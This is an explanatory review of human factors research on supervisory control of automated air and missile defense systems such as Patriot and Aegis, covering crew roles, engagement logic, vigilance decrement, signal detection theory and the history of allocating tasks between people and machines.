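# Human factors lessons from supervisory control of automated air and missile defense

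## What an air-defense crew supervises

Automated air and missile defense systems use radar, computers and guided missiles to detect approaching aircraft and missiles, identify the threats, and shoot them down. Much of the research on the crews concerns two American systems. Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard system, with a radar that covers every direction. Patriot is the US Army's truck-mounted system, which entered service in 1984. Each can take an engagement from first detection to missile launch with little or no human action, so the crews mostly monitor the system and step in when they think it has made a mistake. Human factors researchers, who study how people perform as parts of working systems, examine how well crews can do this job and how design and training affect it.

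Researchers call this work supervisory control, in which a person sets up, monitors and can override an automated system that carries out the task. *The Human Side of Automation*, an Army primer (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's interest in spaceflight. Commands can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, which makes it hard to steer from the ground in real time, so Sheridan proposed placing part of the control on board. The human operator keeps five functions: planning, teaching the computer (by setting its modes and limits), monitoring it, intervening when something looks wrong, and learning from the result.

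Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, adapted the concept of supervisory control to air defense. They write that the operator has to understand how the mission, the system's settings and the crew's roles fit together, enter settings that suit the mission, read the displays correctly, respond to them, and adapt when conditions change. Much of this work happens before any target appears.

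### The people at the consoles

A Patriot battalion normally has six firing batteries, each with one radar and up to eight launchers. The crew controls the battery from the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. Nobody mans the radar or the launchers during an air battle, according to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987); the control station runs them remotely. The three people inside are a tactical control officer, an enlisted tactical control assistant, and a communications operator. Only the officer and the assistant work at the weapon's displays. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft.

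The battalion has a similar shelter, the information and coordination central, where a tactical director and an assistant sit. The shelter has no radar. Its computer merges the tracks that the batteries report and recommends which battery should fire, and the director settles disagreements between units about which side a tracked aircraft belongs to. The battalion answers to a brigade, and Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force.

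On a warship, the crew does the same work in the combat information center (CIC), where it views sensor data and decides on engagements. In a 1945 definition that the Navy Department Library preserves, the commander of the US Fleet described the CIC chiefly as a place for keeping the commanding officer informed about nearby aircraft and ships. A modern CIC also holds the consoles that fire the weapons.

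*Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) lists eleven watchstanders (people on duty at assigned posts) in the air-defense team of an Aegis cruiser that coordinates the defense of a carrier group. Some posts come in pairs because the cruiser must defend both the group and itself. One tactical action officer (TAO) controls air defense for the group and makes the major decisions, including the release of weapons. A second TAO leads the team for the ship itself. Each works with an anti-air warfare coordinator. The ship's coordinator directs the detection and identification of aircraft, and the group's coordinator assigns friendly fighters and orders ships to use their weapons.

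Under these officers, an identification supervisor sends IFF (identification friend or foe) challenges to unknown aircraft. These are coded radio questions that friendly aircraft answer with coded replies to identify themselves. The supervisor also begins querying or warning an aircraft when directed. A missile systems supervisor fires the ship's missiles on orders. The remaining watchstanders run the radar, detect electronic emissions, follow friendly aircraft, exchange data with other ships and keep the equipment working.

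The ship's commanding officer, who is above the watch team, decides beforehand how much authority the TAO will have to release weapons. *Battle Orders*, a set of Navy course slides hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recommends that commanders put this in writing. It also recommends engagement criteria or preplanned responses for a sudden shift from calm to combat.

### One engagement, step by step

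An imagined case shows how the work divides between machine and crew. A friendly fighter with a broken transponder, the radio set that answers IFF challenges, is flying home past a Patriot battery. Most of what follows comes from the 1987 manual, which describes Patriot as a weapon against aircraft. Upgrades from 1988 onward added a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles.

Detection comes first. A computer steers the radar beam electronically through an assigned sector while the antenna stays still. The crew sets the lowest search angle beforehand to suit the terrain. It can also narrow the sector during the battle, though the Army discouraged this because it can only reduce coverage. The battalion's displays do not show the reduction.

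When the radar detects the fighter, the software opens a track, which is a running record of one object's position, course, speed and assigned labels. This one is track 214. The battery reports it to the battalion, whose computer compares it with other units' tracks so that one aircraft does not appear as several. An operator can drop the track, but the radar will probably find the fighter again if it is still in the search area.

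The next two steps, classification and identification, are easily confused. Classification determines what kind of object a track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and identification determines whether it is friendly, hostile or unknown. People in the field use the terms loosely. Calfee and Rowe, for example, write of "classifying" an aircraft when they mean deciding whether it is friendly. The 1987 manual has no separate classification step, but a later manual chapter, the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, lists classification and identification as distinct functions of the radar.

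The software could mislabel Track 214 at either step. Labeling it a ballistic missile would be a classification error, because the object is an aircraft. If the software correctly labels it an aircraft but then calls it hostile, that is an identification error. The two errors need different checks. A working transponder would expose the mistaken "hostile" label at once. It would help less with the mistaken "missile" label, because nobody expects a missile to answer an IFF challenge and its silence looks normal. The crew would have to notice that the track's speed or flight path did not fit a missile.

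If the software classifies the track correctly, it then identifies the aircraft by keeping a running score. A track gains points for meeting friendly criteria, such as flying inside a safe-passage corridor or giving a good IFF reply. It loses points for behavior that the crew's settings define as hostile, such as entering a prohibited zone, jamming radar, or coming from an area marked as enemy territory. Every few seconds the software converts the total into an identity. Track 214 has no transponder, has strayed from its corridor, and is coming from the enemy's side, so its score falls low enough for the software to label it "hostile".

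The officer or the assistant can overrule that label by pressing a switch, and a higher headquarters can also overrule it. A human label generally overrides the software's, with two exceptions. A valid reply to Mode 4, one of the IFF codes, makes the track a "true friend" regardless of what anyone has entered, although the operator can then revoke that identity by hand. If an operator presses "unknown" while automatic identification is running, this only clears the old label, so the software can assign "hostile" again.

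Before assessing the threat, the software checks whether the rules in force allow an engagement. Those rules combine the track's identity with a weapons control status, which can differ between blocks of airspace.

| Status of the airspace | Friend | Unknown | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | No engagement | Automatic engagement possible | Automatic engagement possible |
| Weapons tight | No engagement | No automatic engagement | Automatic engagement possible |
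| Weapons hold | No engagement | No automatic engagement | Manual engagement only |

If nobody selects a status, the battery defaults to weapons tight. Track 214, now "hostile", is eligible there.

The software assesses a threat by taking the time the target needs to reach a defended place and subtracting the flight time of an intercepting missile. If a fighter would reach a defended airfield in 100 seconds and the missile needs 40, the crew has 60 seconds in which a launch can still protect the airfield. The software then ranks eligible targets in a queue, mainly by the importance of the place they threaten, and recalculates the order every second. A blinking track number indicates that the order on the operator's screen is out of date, and the new order appears only when the operator presses the switch again.

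The battalion's computer compares the batteries that could reach a target and recommends a first and second choice for engaging it. It also estimates when an intercept will have an acceptable chance of success. The battery's software marks targets that hills are likely to hide from the radar before the missile arrives. It does not delay an automatic launch against these targets; the Army left that decision to the operator.

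When a missile launches, the control station sends it instructions and the radar guides it toward the target. The crew can still abort the missile in flight. Shutting off the radar destroys all of the battery's missiles in the air, but the battery also loses every track. After the engagement, the system assesses the result, and a report of a confirmed or probable kill removes the target from the battalion's queue.

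### Who has to act

Patriot has two engagement modes that differ in what happens if the crew does nothing. In semiautomatic mode, the software finds, labels and ranks targets, but launches at a target only if an operator commands that engagement. The system rejects the command if no launcher is available, if the track's identity or the weapons control status rules out the shot, or if fewer than five seconds have passed since the last command. In automatic mode, the software launches at eligible targets unless someone stops it.

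These two arrangements are commonly called human in the loop, where a person must approve an action before the machine takes it, and human on the loop, where a person watches the machine act and can intervene. Patriot also has separate automatic and manual modes for identification, so a crew can approve every shot and still rely on the software's identification of the target when deciding whether to fire.

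In automatic mode, a target stays on the queue for a minimum time before launch so that the operator can override the engagement. The battalion sets this operator override time at between 0 and 30 seconds, and at 0 the operator has no guaranteed time to intervene.

How much control this leaves the operator is debatable. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years with the system as an Army psychologist, including work on the Army's inquiry into Patriot's vigilance problems after the friendly-fire incidents of 2003. Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" at which an operator can influence the engagement logic. The 1987 manual lists some, such as relabeling a track as friendly or putting the whole area on weapons hold. These actions block one engagement or a whole class of them, but they do not let the operator adjust how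 the software weighs the evidence, which seems to be Hawley's complaint.

Army guidance on which mode to use has also changed. Hawley recalls that the Army first told units not to use automatic mode, whose logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. By 1987 the Army called automatic engagement the preferred mode because it expected future battles to be intense. Ballistic missiles added another reason, since Hawley considers those engagements too fast and complex for a person to approve each step.

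Aegis also ranges from firing on human orders, with the missile systems supervisor waiting for an order, to reacting automatically. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, presents it as the Navy's first system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air attack. But Aegis operators configure the automation by entering "doctrine statements", each of which sets an automatic action for targets that meet specific conditions. What the watch team must do about a track therefore depends on which statements are active and whether the track meets their conditions.

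### Judgment before the fight

With both doctrine statements and Patriot's scoring criteria, people decide in advance what should count as dangerous, and the computer applies that decision to each track much faster than a crew could. These rules can also use distance. Calfee and Rowe's simulation lets its user set the ranges for querying and warning an aircraft, such as 30 and 20 nautical miles.

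In Patriot, several people share this advance work. A crew cannot change the points for each criterion, but it can choose among three fixed sets for peacetime, heightened alert and war. Battalion staff prepare the tactical data, including corridors, zones and defended places, and the battalion's computer can send these data to every battery. The officer in the control station may therefore be supervising the results of choices that other people made hours earlier.

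Crews can easily make mistakes at this stage that are hard to see later. The U.S. Army warned that batteries using different point sets could produce many conflicts over identity. It also reminded crews to enter their own battery on the list of defended places, because the software will not otherwise treat it as something to protect.

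## 1940s to 1960s: Radar watchkeeping, vigilance and signal detection

An operator can correct a mistaken label or setting only after noticing it, and the mistake may come after hours in which nothing has gone wrong. Psychologists began to study this kind of watching during the Second World War. British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay searched their scopes for the blips that showed German U-boats. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews, reports that these observers missed more blips as a watch went on, even though they were well trained and wanted to succeed. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) reports that Lindsley and associates found the same decline in the United States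 in 1944, using simulated radar scopes.

### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar scope with a 6-inch pointer that moved around a blank white circle, one step each second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report the jump. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives a rate of 12 jumps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. The figures would both be right if the jumps all came in the first 20 minutes of each half-hour. Participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

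Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Researchers call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments reproduced it. In most of them the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

The half-hour break fully restored performance. Mackworth also had some participants wait for a telephone call during the watch. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came after an hour and a voice encouraged them to try harder. Mackworth told another group to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone", but the warning had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. They regard the telephone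 call as an interruption, whereas Shalev stresses its motivating message. The experiment does not seem to separate the two effects.

The US Army tested ways to reduce the decline in vigilance during a watch. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments that the Army's air defense research unit ran at Fort Bliss, Texas, with about 600 National Guard trainees. A trainee sat in a soundproof booth and watched a light travel around a ring of 20 red lamps. The signal was a lamp that failed to light, which happened 24 times an hour in some experiments and 6 in others. Trainees who watched alone for 90 minutes got worse. Those who took a 10-minute rest after each half-hour performed at an almost constant high level at both signal rates. Trainees also did better when an officer supervised them, or when they worked in pairs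 and could talk about the signals.

Bergum and Lehr gave each pair a combined score, so a higher score for pairs does not necessarily mean that either person was more alert. Two people who each catch 70% of signals independently will together catch 91%. When partners could not discuss the signals, pairing gave no reliable benefit. Their individual scores also tended to be alike (correlations of 0.71 and 0.77), so a poor watcher often sat beside another poor watcher. A second person at a Patriot console may therefore add less protection than the calculation for independent watchers suggests.

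### Why performance falls

One explanation for the decline in vigilance is that a dull, unchanging display gives the brain too little stimulation to stay alert. Adams tested this low-arousal hypothesis for the US Air Force by adding different kinds of stimulation to a watch. Making participants take a simple decision about each signal was the only addition that prevented the decline. More frequent signals, more objects on the display, wider head movements and a memory task all failed to prevent it. Adams kept the hypothesis but advised "considerable caution" about it.

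Others explained the decline by expectancy. People new to a task overestimate how often signals will come, and they report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account. The effects of training also fit it, since people who practice with frequent signals do better on later watches, regardless of the signal rate on those watches. But expectancy does not easily explain why rest restores performance, because half an hour away from the clock does not teach people that jumps are common.

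A later theory holds that watching is hard work and depletes a limited supply of mental resources. This fits what people report. In one experiment that *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes, self-rated fatigue rose by 120% over a 40-minute watch, and in others participants rated the workload of vigilance tasks near the top of the scale. Stress hormones also rise. But if watching drains a limited supply, extra work should make the decline worse, and in Adams's experiments on decisions it removed the decline. Klein and Feltmate think several causes operate at once, to different degrees in different tasks.

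### Do laboratory watches exaggerate the problem?

Mackworth's clock resembled an early radar scope, on which a faint signal appeared only briefly. The newer displays used in computerized air defense showed symbols that stayed on the screen. Adams therefore built a simulated air-defense display, 22 inches across, on which letters and numbers represented aircraft moving slowly through a 1,000-mile area. Participants watched for three hours and pressed buttons when a letter G beside an aircraft changed to F. The change lasted 20 seconds and occurred on average once a minute or once every five minutes.

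In the first experiment, with six aircraft, participants detected at least 96% of the changes in every condition. They became slower, but across the whole research program the slowing never exceeded two seconds and was usually less than one. Participants who also had to judge where the aircraft was and whether its number was odd or even showed no reliable slowing. Performance did not decline cumulatively over ten daily sessions. Adams concluded that the vigilance decrement was not a serious threat to most systems of this kind.

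A two-second delay would rarely matter to a crew that has a minute to act, which is a strong objection to applying Mackworth's results directly. The objection has limits, though, because the participants knew exactly which change to look for. A crew member looking for a mislabeled aircraft may have to combine its speed, its route and a missing IFF reply, and no letter changes on the screen when the software is wrong. Participants were also slower to notice changes in an aircraft far from the others, which is the kind of track a crew might need to examine, and this effect grew during the watch.

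Laboratory tasks may understate the problem because people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and even one signal every five minutes is frequent compared with actual attacks. Some evidence from more realistic settings also points to a decline. In 1989 Johnson and McMenemy had US soldiers stand three hours of simulated sentry duty in a foxhole and fire at pop-up silhouettes. The soldiers became slower to detect the targets, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

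### From radar receivers to human observers

Mackworth counted missed signals, but a count of misses does not show whether the observer could not see the signal or saw something and did not think it worth reporting. Radar engineers had already met a similar problem. A receiver always picks up random noise, and a weak echo adds only a little to it, so the same reading can come from noise alone or from noise plus an echo. Somebody has to decide how high a reading must be before it counts as a target.

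In the early 1950s, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group (Acoustics Today, 2021). They published the theory with Fox in 1954. Their colleague Spike Tanner applied it to human perception, and *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) used it to analyze how people detect a light against a lit background. In signal detection theory, the observer always has some evidence and must decide whether it is enough. Psychologists had often assumed instead that a person either senses a signal or does not, and that false reports are guesses.

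Suppose an operator has to decide whether tracks are hostile. "Signal" means a hostile track and "noise" means any other track. A single number, x, summarizes all the evidence about a track, and is higher when the track looks more hostile. Non-hostile tracks vary in how hostile they look, so their values of x form a bell curve. Hostile tracks form a second bell curve, further to the right. The curves overlap because some friendly aircraft look threatening and some hostile ones do not.

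Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same width. The criterion, c, is the value of x above which the operator says "hostile". Calling a hostile track hostile is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Calling a non-hostile track hostile is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection.

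If c is measured from the center of the noise curve, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, then:

hit rate = Φ(d′ − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

Researchers can also calculate d′ from the observed hit and false-alarm rates, and they need both to do so. They convert each rate into standard deviations with z, the inverse of Φ, and subtract: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

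With d′ = 3, two operators who can tell hostile from non-hostile tracks equally well may still get very different results:

| Criterion (standard deviations above the noise mean) | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 2.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The second operator wrongly labels about 6 of every 1,000 non-hostile tracks as hostile, compared with 67 for the first, but misses almost a third of the hostile ones.

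### Where to set the criterion

Which operator is right depends on how common hostile tracks are and what each error costs. The operator should say "hostile" when the expected benefit of doing so is greater than the expected benefit of letting the track pass. Working this through gives a rule about the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the track were hostile than if it were not. The operator should say "hostile" when this ratio exceeds

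β = (P(non-hostile) ÷ P(hostile)) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss).

P is the probability of each kind of track before the operator looks at the evidence. For two bell curves of equal width, the matching criterion is

c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If hostile and non-hostile tracks are equally common and the payoffs balance, β is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best criterion in the example is 1.5. If there are 20 non-hostile tracks for every hostile one, β is 20 and the best criterion rises to 2.5. Now suppose a commander decides that the stakes on a hostile track (the bottom line of the payoff fraction) are 20 times those on a non-hostile one. This cancels the effect of the base rate, and the best criterion goes back to 1.5.

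In this way, orders can change the number of friendly aircraft at risk without anyone becoming better or worse at identification. A recent attack can do the same, because it gives the crew reason to think hostile tracks are more common and makes the consequences of another miss feel more immediate. If the crew's criterion then drops from 2.5 to 1.5, the crew will catch more hostile tracks and may seem more alert, but it will also make about eleven times as many false alarms, because the two curves overlap as much as before. To reduce both kinds of error, the crew needs better evidence or better skill in using it, such as a working transponder on the friendly aircraft or a clearer display.

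In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people adjusted in this way. Observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disk was slightly larger. These rows made up 2% to 36% of the total. When they were more common, observers made more hits but also more false alarms.

The effects of stress are harder to predict. In experiments with loud continuous noise, people answered "sure yes" and "sure no" more often and "unsure" less. *Vigilance and Target Detection* interprets this as cautious and risky criteria moving closer together, so noise could make a previously lenient observer stricter. Severe heat and lack of sleep can also lower sensitivity. Stress therefore does not always make people quicker to say "hostile", but nothing in these findings suggests that a frightened crew is better at telling friend from enemy.

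### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion?

According to signal detection theory, observers who report fewer signals late in a watch, as Mackworth's did, may have become less able to see them or may have begun to demand more evidence. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent argued for the second explanation. Two experiments published in 1963 gave conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, although hits did not decline in their study. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that occasionally paused and found that sensitivity fell.

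Much of the disagreement seemed to come from differences between the tasks. Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and found that observers' criteria consistently became stricter, while sensitivity fell less often, by about 20% when it did. In 1979 Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory, for example to judge whether a tone is louder than usual. Parasuraman's own experiment with tones fitted this rule. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in a much wider range of tasks.

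Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these losses of sensitivity were not real. Most vigilance tasks produce very few false alarms. If the operator with d′ = 3 raises the criterion from 2.5 to 3 during the watch, hits fall from 69% to 50% and false alarms fall from 0.6% to 0.1%. In 100 trials without a signal, the operator will probably make zero or one false alarm, both early and late in the watch. The experimenter sees hits fall while false alarms stay about the same, and the d′ formula gives a loss of sensitivity even though only the criterion changed. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond detection rate* that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to estimate sensitivity or the criterion reliably.

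To get more false alarms, Thomson and colleagues asked people to look for names of four-legged animals and added the names of other animals as lures. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, they found that the criterion became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that their argument ignored much of the older research, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

Jerison and Pickett raised a third possibility in 1963, that the observer may stop attending for a while. During such a lapse the observer makes no hits and no false alarms, which in the totals can look like a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. One recent experiment varied the strength of the signals to separate the three causes and found evidence of all of them. When researchers applied the same method to a large existing data set, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses.

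Reviews from 2025 have not settled the question. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports the argument that motivation and effort lead people to adopt a stricter criterion, and that this may account for much of the decline. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artifacts, but think it unwarranted to dismiss them all. They want researchers to repeat the older comparisons between tasks, using methods that avoid the artifact. On present evidence, the shift to a stricter criterion is much better established than the loss of sensitivity.

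Frequent practice targets might keep an operator's criterion from becoming too strict, but they would do little for someone who cannot distinguish the tracks on the display. In air defense, an operator whom practice targets have taught to expect hostile tracks may also fire on a friendly one, whereas a lookout's false alarm usually leads only to a second look. When the "signal" is a software error, an operator with a stricter criterion lets more errors stand, a problem that later researchers studied as complacency.

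Studies that apply this analysis directly to hostile-track classification are hard to find. *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*, by Fox, Stephenson and colleagues, comes close. It uses a task modeled on the work of Aegis operators, but the task concerns finding, following and responding to targets on a radar screen under high workload. To estimate d′ and the criterion for hostile labels, researchers would need many decisions about tracks whose true identity they know, including enough errors. Simulators could supply this data, but combat seldom does, and nobody can calculate from a single shootdown whether the crew had poor sensitivity or a lenient criterion.

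## 1951 to 1978: Dividing work between people and machines

If people miss more signals as a watch goes on, designers have to ask whether a person should be doing the watching at all. Researchers use the term function allocation for deciding which tasks a person does and which a machine does. The theory grew out of American aviation and defense research, funded mostly by the armed services and aviation agencies. Later writers usually trace it to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which proposed a long-range program of research on how controllers and pilots should work with future equipment.

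The Air Navigation Development Board, which worked with the Air Force, the Navy and the Civil Aeronautics Administration, paid for the report through the National Research Council. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited it. Ten psychologists wrote the first draft during a ten-day meeting in August 1950, then revised it three times with advice from more than 25 outside experts.

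To plan the research, the group had to guess what people would be doing in the control system of the future. It considered four possibilities:

- The system is fully automatic and has no human operators.
- Machines control traffic, and people monitor them and take over in emergencies.
- Machines do most of the work, but people routinely perform certain critical functions.
- People keep primary control, with better displays, computers and communications.

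### The Fitts list

To help choose among these, the group listed what people and the machines of 1951 each did better.

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Doing repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Keeping large amounts of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
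| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries rested on measurements. In one experiment, disoriented pilots began leveling the aircraft by instruments an average of 1.55 seconds after their blindfolds came off. An autopilot would have reacted much faster. The authors called some of their other statements "little better than informed opinions".

Fitts and colleagues offered the list as a starting point, not as a rule for designers. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and they made the relative abilities of people and machines the first subject of their research program. They also named considerations that the list leaves out, such as cost, training and loss of skill. For example, they noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may become worse at flying by hand.

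The same chapter argues against giving people the monitoring role. Citing Mackworth, it calls monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert. It adds that someone who takes over in an emergency must already understand the traffic, including what happened shortly before the failure. The authors preferred to have machines monitor people, for example by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They expected disagreement and proposed testing their view in places such as power plants and military lookout posts.

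The list can therefore mislead a designer who reads it without the surrounding chapter. Such a designer could follow the right-hand column exactly by giving every routine task to the machine, but the person would then be left mostly with monitoring and would lose the activity that keeps them informed.

### Early computerized air defense

In 1951 the Air Force had Lincoln Laboratory set up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop air defenses for North America. The laboratory's largest project became the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) describes how SAGE's computers collected radar data and helped operators track aircraft, identify them and guide interceptors.

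SAGE's computers took over many of the tasks of manual air defense, but the new system required more people, and each of them needed more skill and closer coordination with the rest of the team. *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal history from the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, puts the operations crew of one SAGE direction center at more than 100 officers and airmen.

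The Navy had a similar problem in a much smaller space. Sailors in the combat information centers of the 1950s plotted aircraft in grease pencil and passed information by voice, and large numbers of fast attackers could overwhelm them. Between 1955 and 1961, the Navy developed the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), which used digital computers to combine the data and share it between ships. *Case Study of the Development of the Naval Tactical Data System* (Graf, 1964) lists separate consoles for detection, tracking, identification, threat evaluation, weapons assignment and the control of interceptors. Operators used them to read the situation and enter instructions.

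The NTDS computer could also evaluate threats and assign weapons, provided that programmers could write strict rules for doing so. This divided the work differently from the Fitts list, because the machine's share depended on what programmers could specify in advance, whether or not a person would have done it better.

Some officers objected to giving the machine even this limited role. In *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, Boslaugh recalls that in 1962 several future captains of guided missile frigates came to the project office to say that no computer would fire their nuclear-tipped missiles. They intended to go to sea with the system switched off.

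Tests of an earlier Navy concept had given engineers some reason for confidence in automation. Project Cornfield, at the University of Illinois, used a computer to evaluate threats, choose interceptors and steer them. The Navy rejected Cornfield for operational use because one ship full of computers would have had to serve the rest of the fleet, but the laboratory kept using it for experiments. In a 1958 test it generally performed very well, with or without human intervention. Sinaiko and Shpiner (1960), in *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System*, then ran it without human intervention against simulated raids of 22, 29 or 37 targets.

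With three interceptors, the system shot down 57% of the targets in the largest raid, and with six it shot down 85%. The strategy people programmed beforehand also made a large difference. When all three interceptors were free to attack anywhere, an average of 2.8 raiders per run reached the protected area. When the program held one back directly over that area, the average fell to 0.6.

These results give little evidence about whether a crew could safely leave the whole job to a computer. Every target gave a strong radar signal with no background noise. Sinaiko and Shpiner measured the number of raiders that got through, the number of targets destroyed, the distance at which they were destroyed, and the number of weapon assignments. None of these measures would have shown an attack on a friendly aircraft to be a mistake. The experiments tested how well the computer matched weapons to targets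 that had already been chosen.

### RAND's simulated crews

While engineers tested automatic control, psychologists at RAND studied how much crews could improve without new equipment. They built a replica of an air defense direction center near Tacoma, Washington, with mock radar scopes that showed flights computed in advance. Marzocco gives the dates and crews of four runs:

| Run | Date | Crew and length |
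|---|---|---|
| Casey | February to June 1952 | 28 college students |
| Cowboy | January and February 1953 | Military crew, about five weeks |
| Cobra | February 1954 | Military crew, five weeks |
| Cogwheel | June 1954 | Air Force crew, two weeks |

In *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, Chapman (1957) writes that each experiment involved about 40 men for six weeks. These figures must be rounded, since the student crew was smaller and Cogwheel was shorter. In Cowboy, the crew worked eight hours a day while the researchers periodically made the problems harder. After an exercise, the crew learned how well it had done.

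The crews eventually handled several times their original load. According to Chapman, they learned to tell important information from unimportant and to take shortcuts in processing it. He attributed the improvement to realistic practice and knowledge of results. Because the crews had both, the experiments do not show how much each contributed.

The simulation also depended heavily on the experimenters, who worked out by hand what happened when a fighter met a bomber. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical paper on the project, reports that RAND's psychologists had to intervene constantly in the system they were observing. This dependence makes it harder to know how large the gains would have been in a real center. The Air Defense Command was impressed enough to give RAND $1.2 million in 1953 to turn the method into a training program for working radar stations.

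The experiments also showed a weakness in any fixed list of human abilities. A designer who measured a crew in its first week would have badly underestimated what it could do a month later, and might have automated tasks the crew was about to master. Chapman, Kennedy and colleagues (1959), in *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, argued that complex systems perform as well as people want only if designers and managers allow crews to adapt how they work.

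### Objections to the list

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan made the best-known attack on the Fitts list in 1963. He accepted the facts in such lists but objected to comparing people with machines at all. A comparison needs a common measure, such as speed, strength or error rate, and these measures suit machines. Once somebody has described a task exactly enough to compare the two, an engineer can usually build a machine that does it better. Applied to every task, the method removes the person from the system. Jordan thought designers should treat people and machines as complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

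Fitts had seen the difficulty a year earlier. He wrote that if psychologists fully understood how a person performed a function, engineers should be able to build a device that performed it as well or better. On this view, people outperform machines only at functions that science has not yet explained. Fitts also called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Jordan's argument weakens a mechanical use of the 1951 report's list more than it weakens the report itself. The human column includes judgment and improvisation, which nobody then knew how to describe in machine terms. But if a designer cannot say what judgment a task requires, the list does not help them decide what information the person needs or how much time to allow.

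Other critics argued that moving a task to a machine changes the work that remains. Sidney Dekker and David Woods wrote in 2002 that using a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses in people, rather than simply replacing a human weakness. Patriot's software, for example, ranks the targets in its queue far faster than an operator could, but the operator now has to watch for the blinking number and call up the new order, which nobody had to do when people ranked the targets themselves.

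Designers may also automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, which may not make a sensible job. In air defense, the leftover duties include tracks that the rules handle badly, such as a friendly fighter with a broken transponder. The operator may have little recent practice with such cases and less than a minute to decide. Lisanne Bainbridge developed this argument in her influential 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

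Defenders of the list reply that it was only meant to be approximate and still describes fairly well how designers divide work. Machines generally collect data and perform routine control, while people diagnose problems and plan. More detailed methods can be more exact, but many apply to only a narrow range of tasks. An engineer cannot determine whether to automate a particular function just from the advice to make people and machines complementary. Sheridan wrote in 2004 that no other allocation model had replaced the list for simplicity and ease of understanding. A 1997 review by Older and colleagues found that practitioners still used it, or some variant, more than any other technique.

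This is a reasonable defense of the list as a first sketch. It supports having software calculate, every second, how long each of dozens of aircraft will take to reach a defended airfield. The match between existing systems and the list is weaker evidence that the designers chose well, because they may have been following the list. Some entries are also out of date, since computers can now learn patterns and general rules from data. And the list doesn't make clear whether people or machines should handle identification, which requires both fast calculation and judgment about unusual cases.

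### Ten levels of automation

The Fitts list treats a task as belonging to either a person or a machine, but the two often share it, as when a computer recommends a target and an officer approves the shot. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), sponsored by the Office of Naval Research, described ten ways of sharing a decision. It dealt with remotely controlled undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Sheridan and Verplank did not think fully autonomous undersea robots were available yet, and favored adding modest computer assistance to vehicles that people still controlled.

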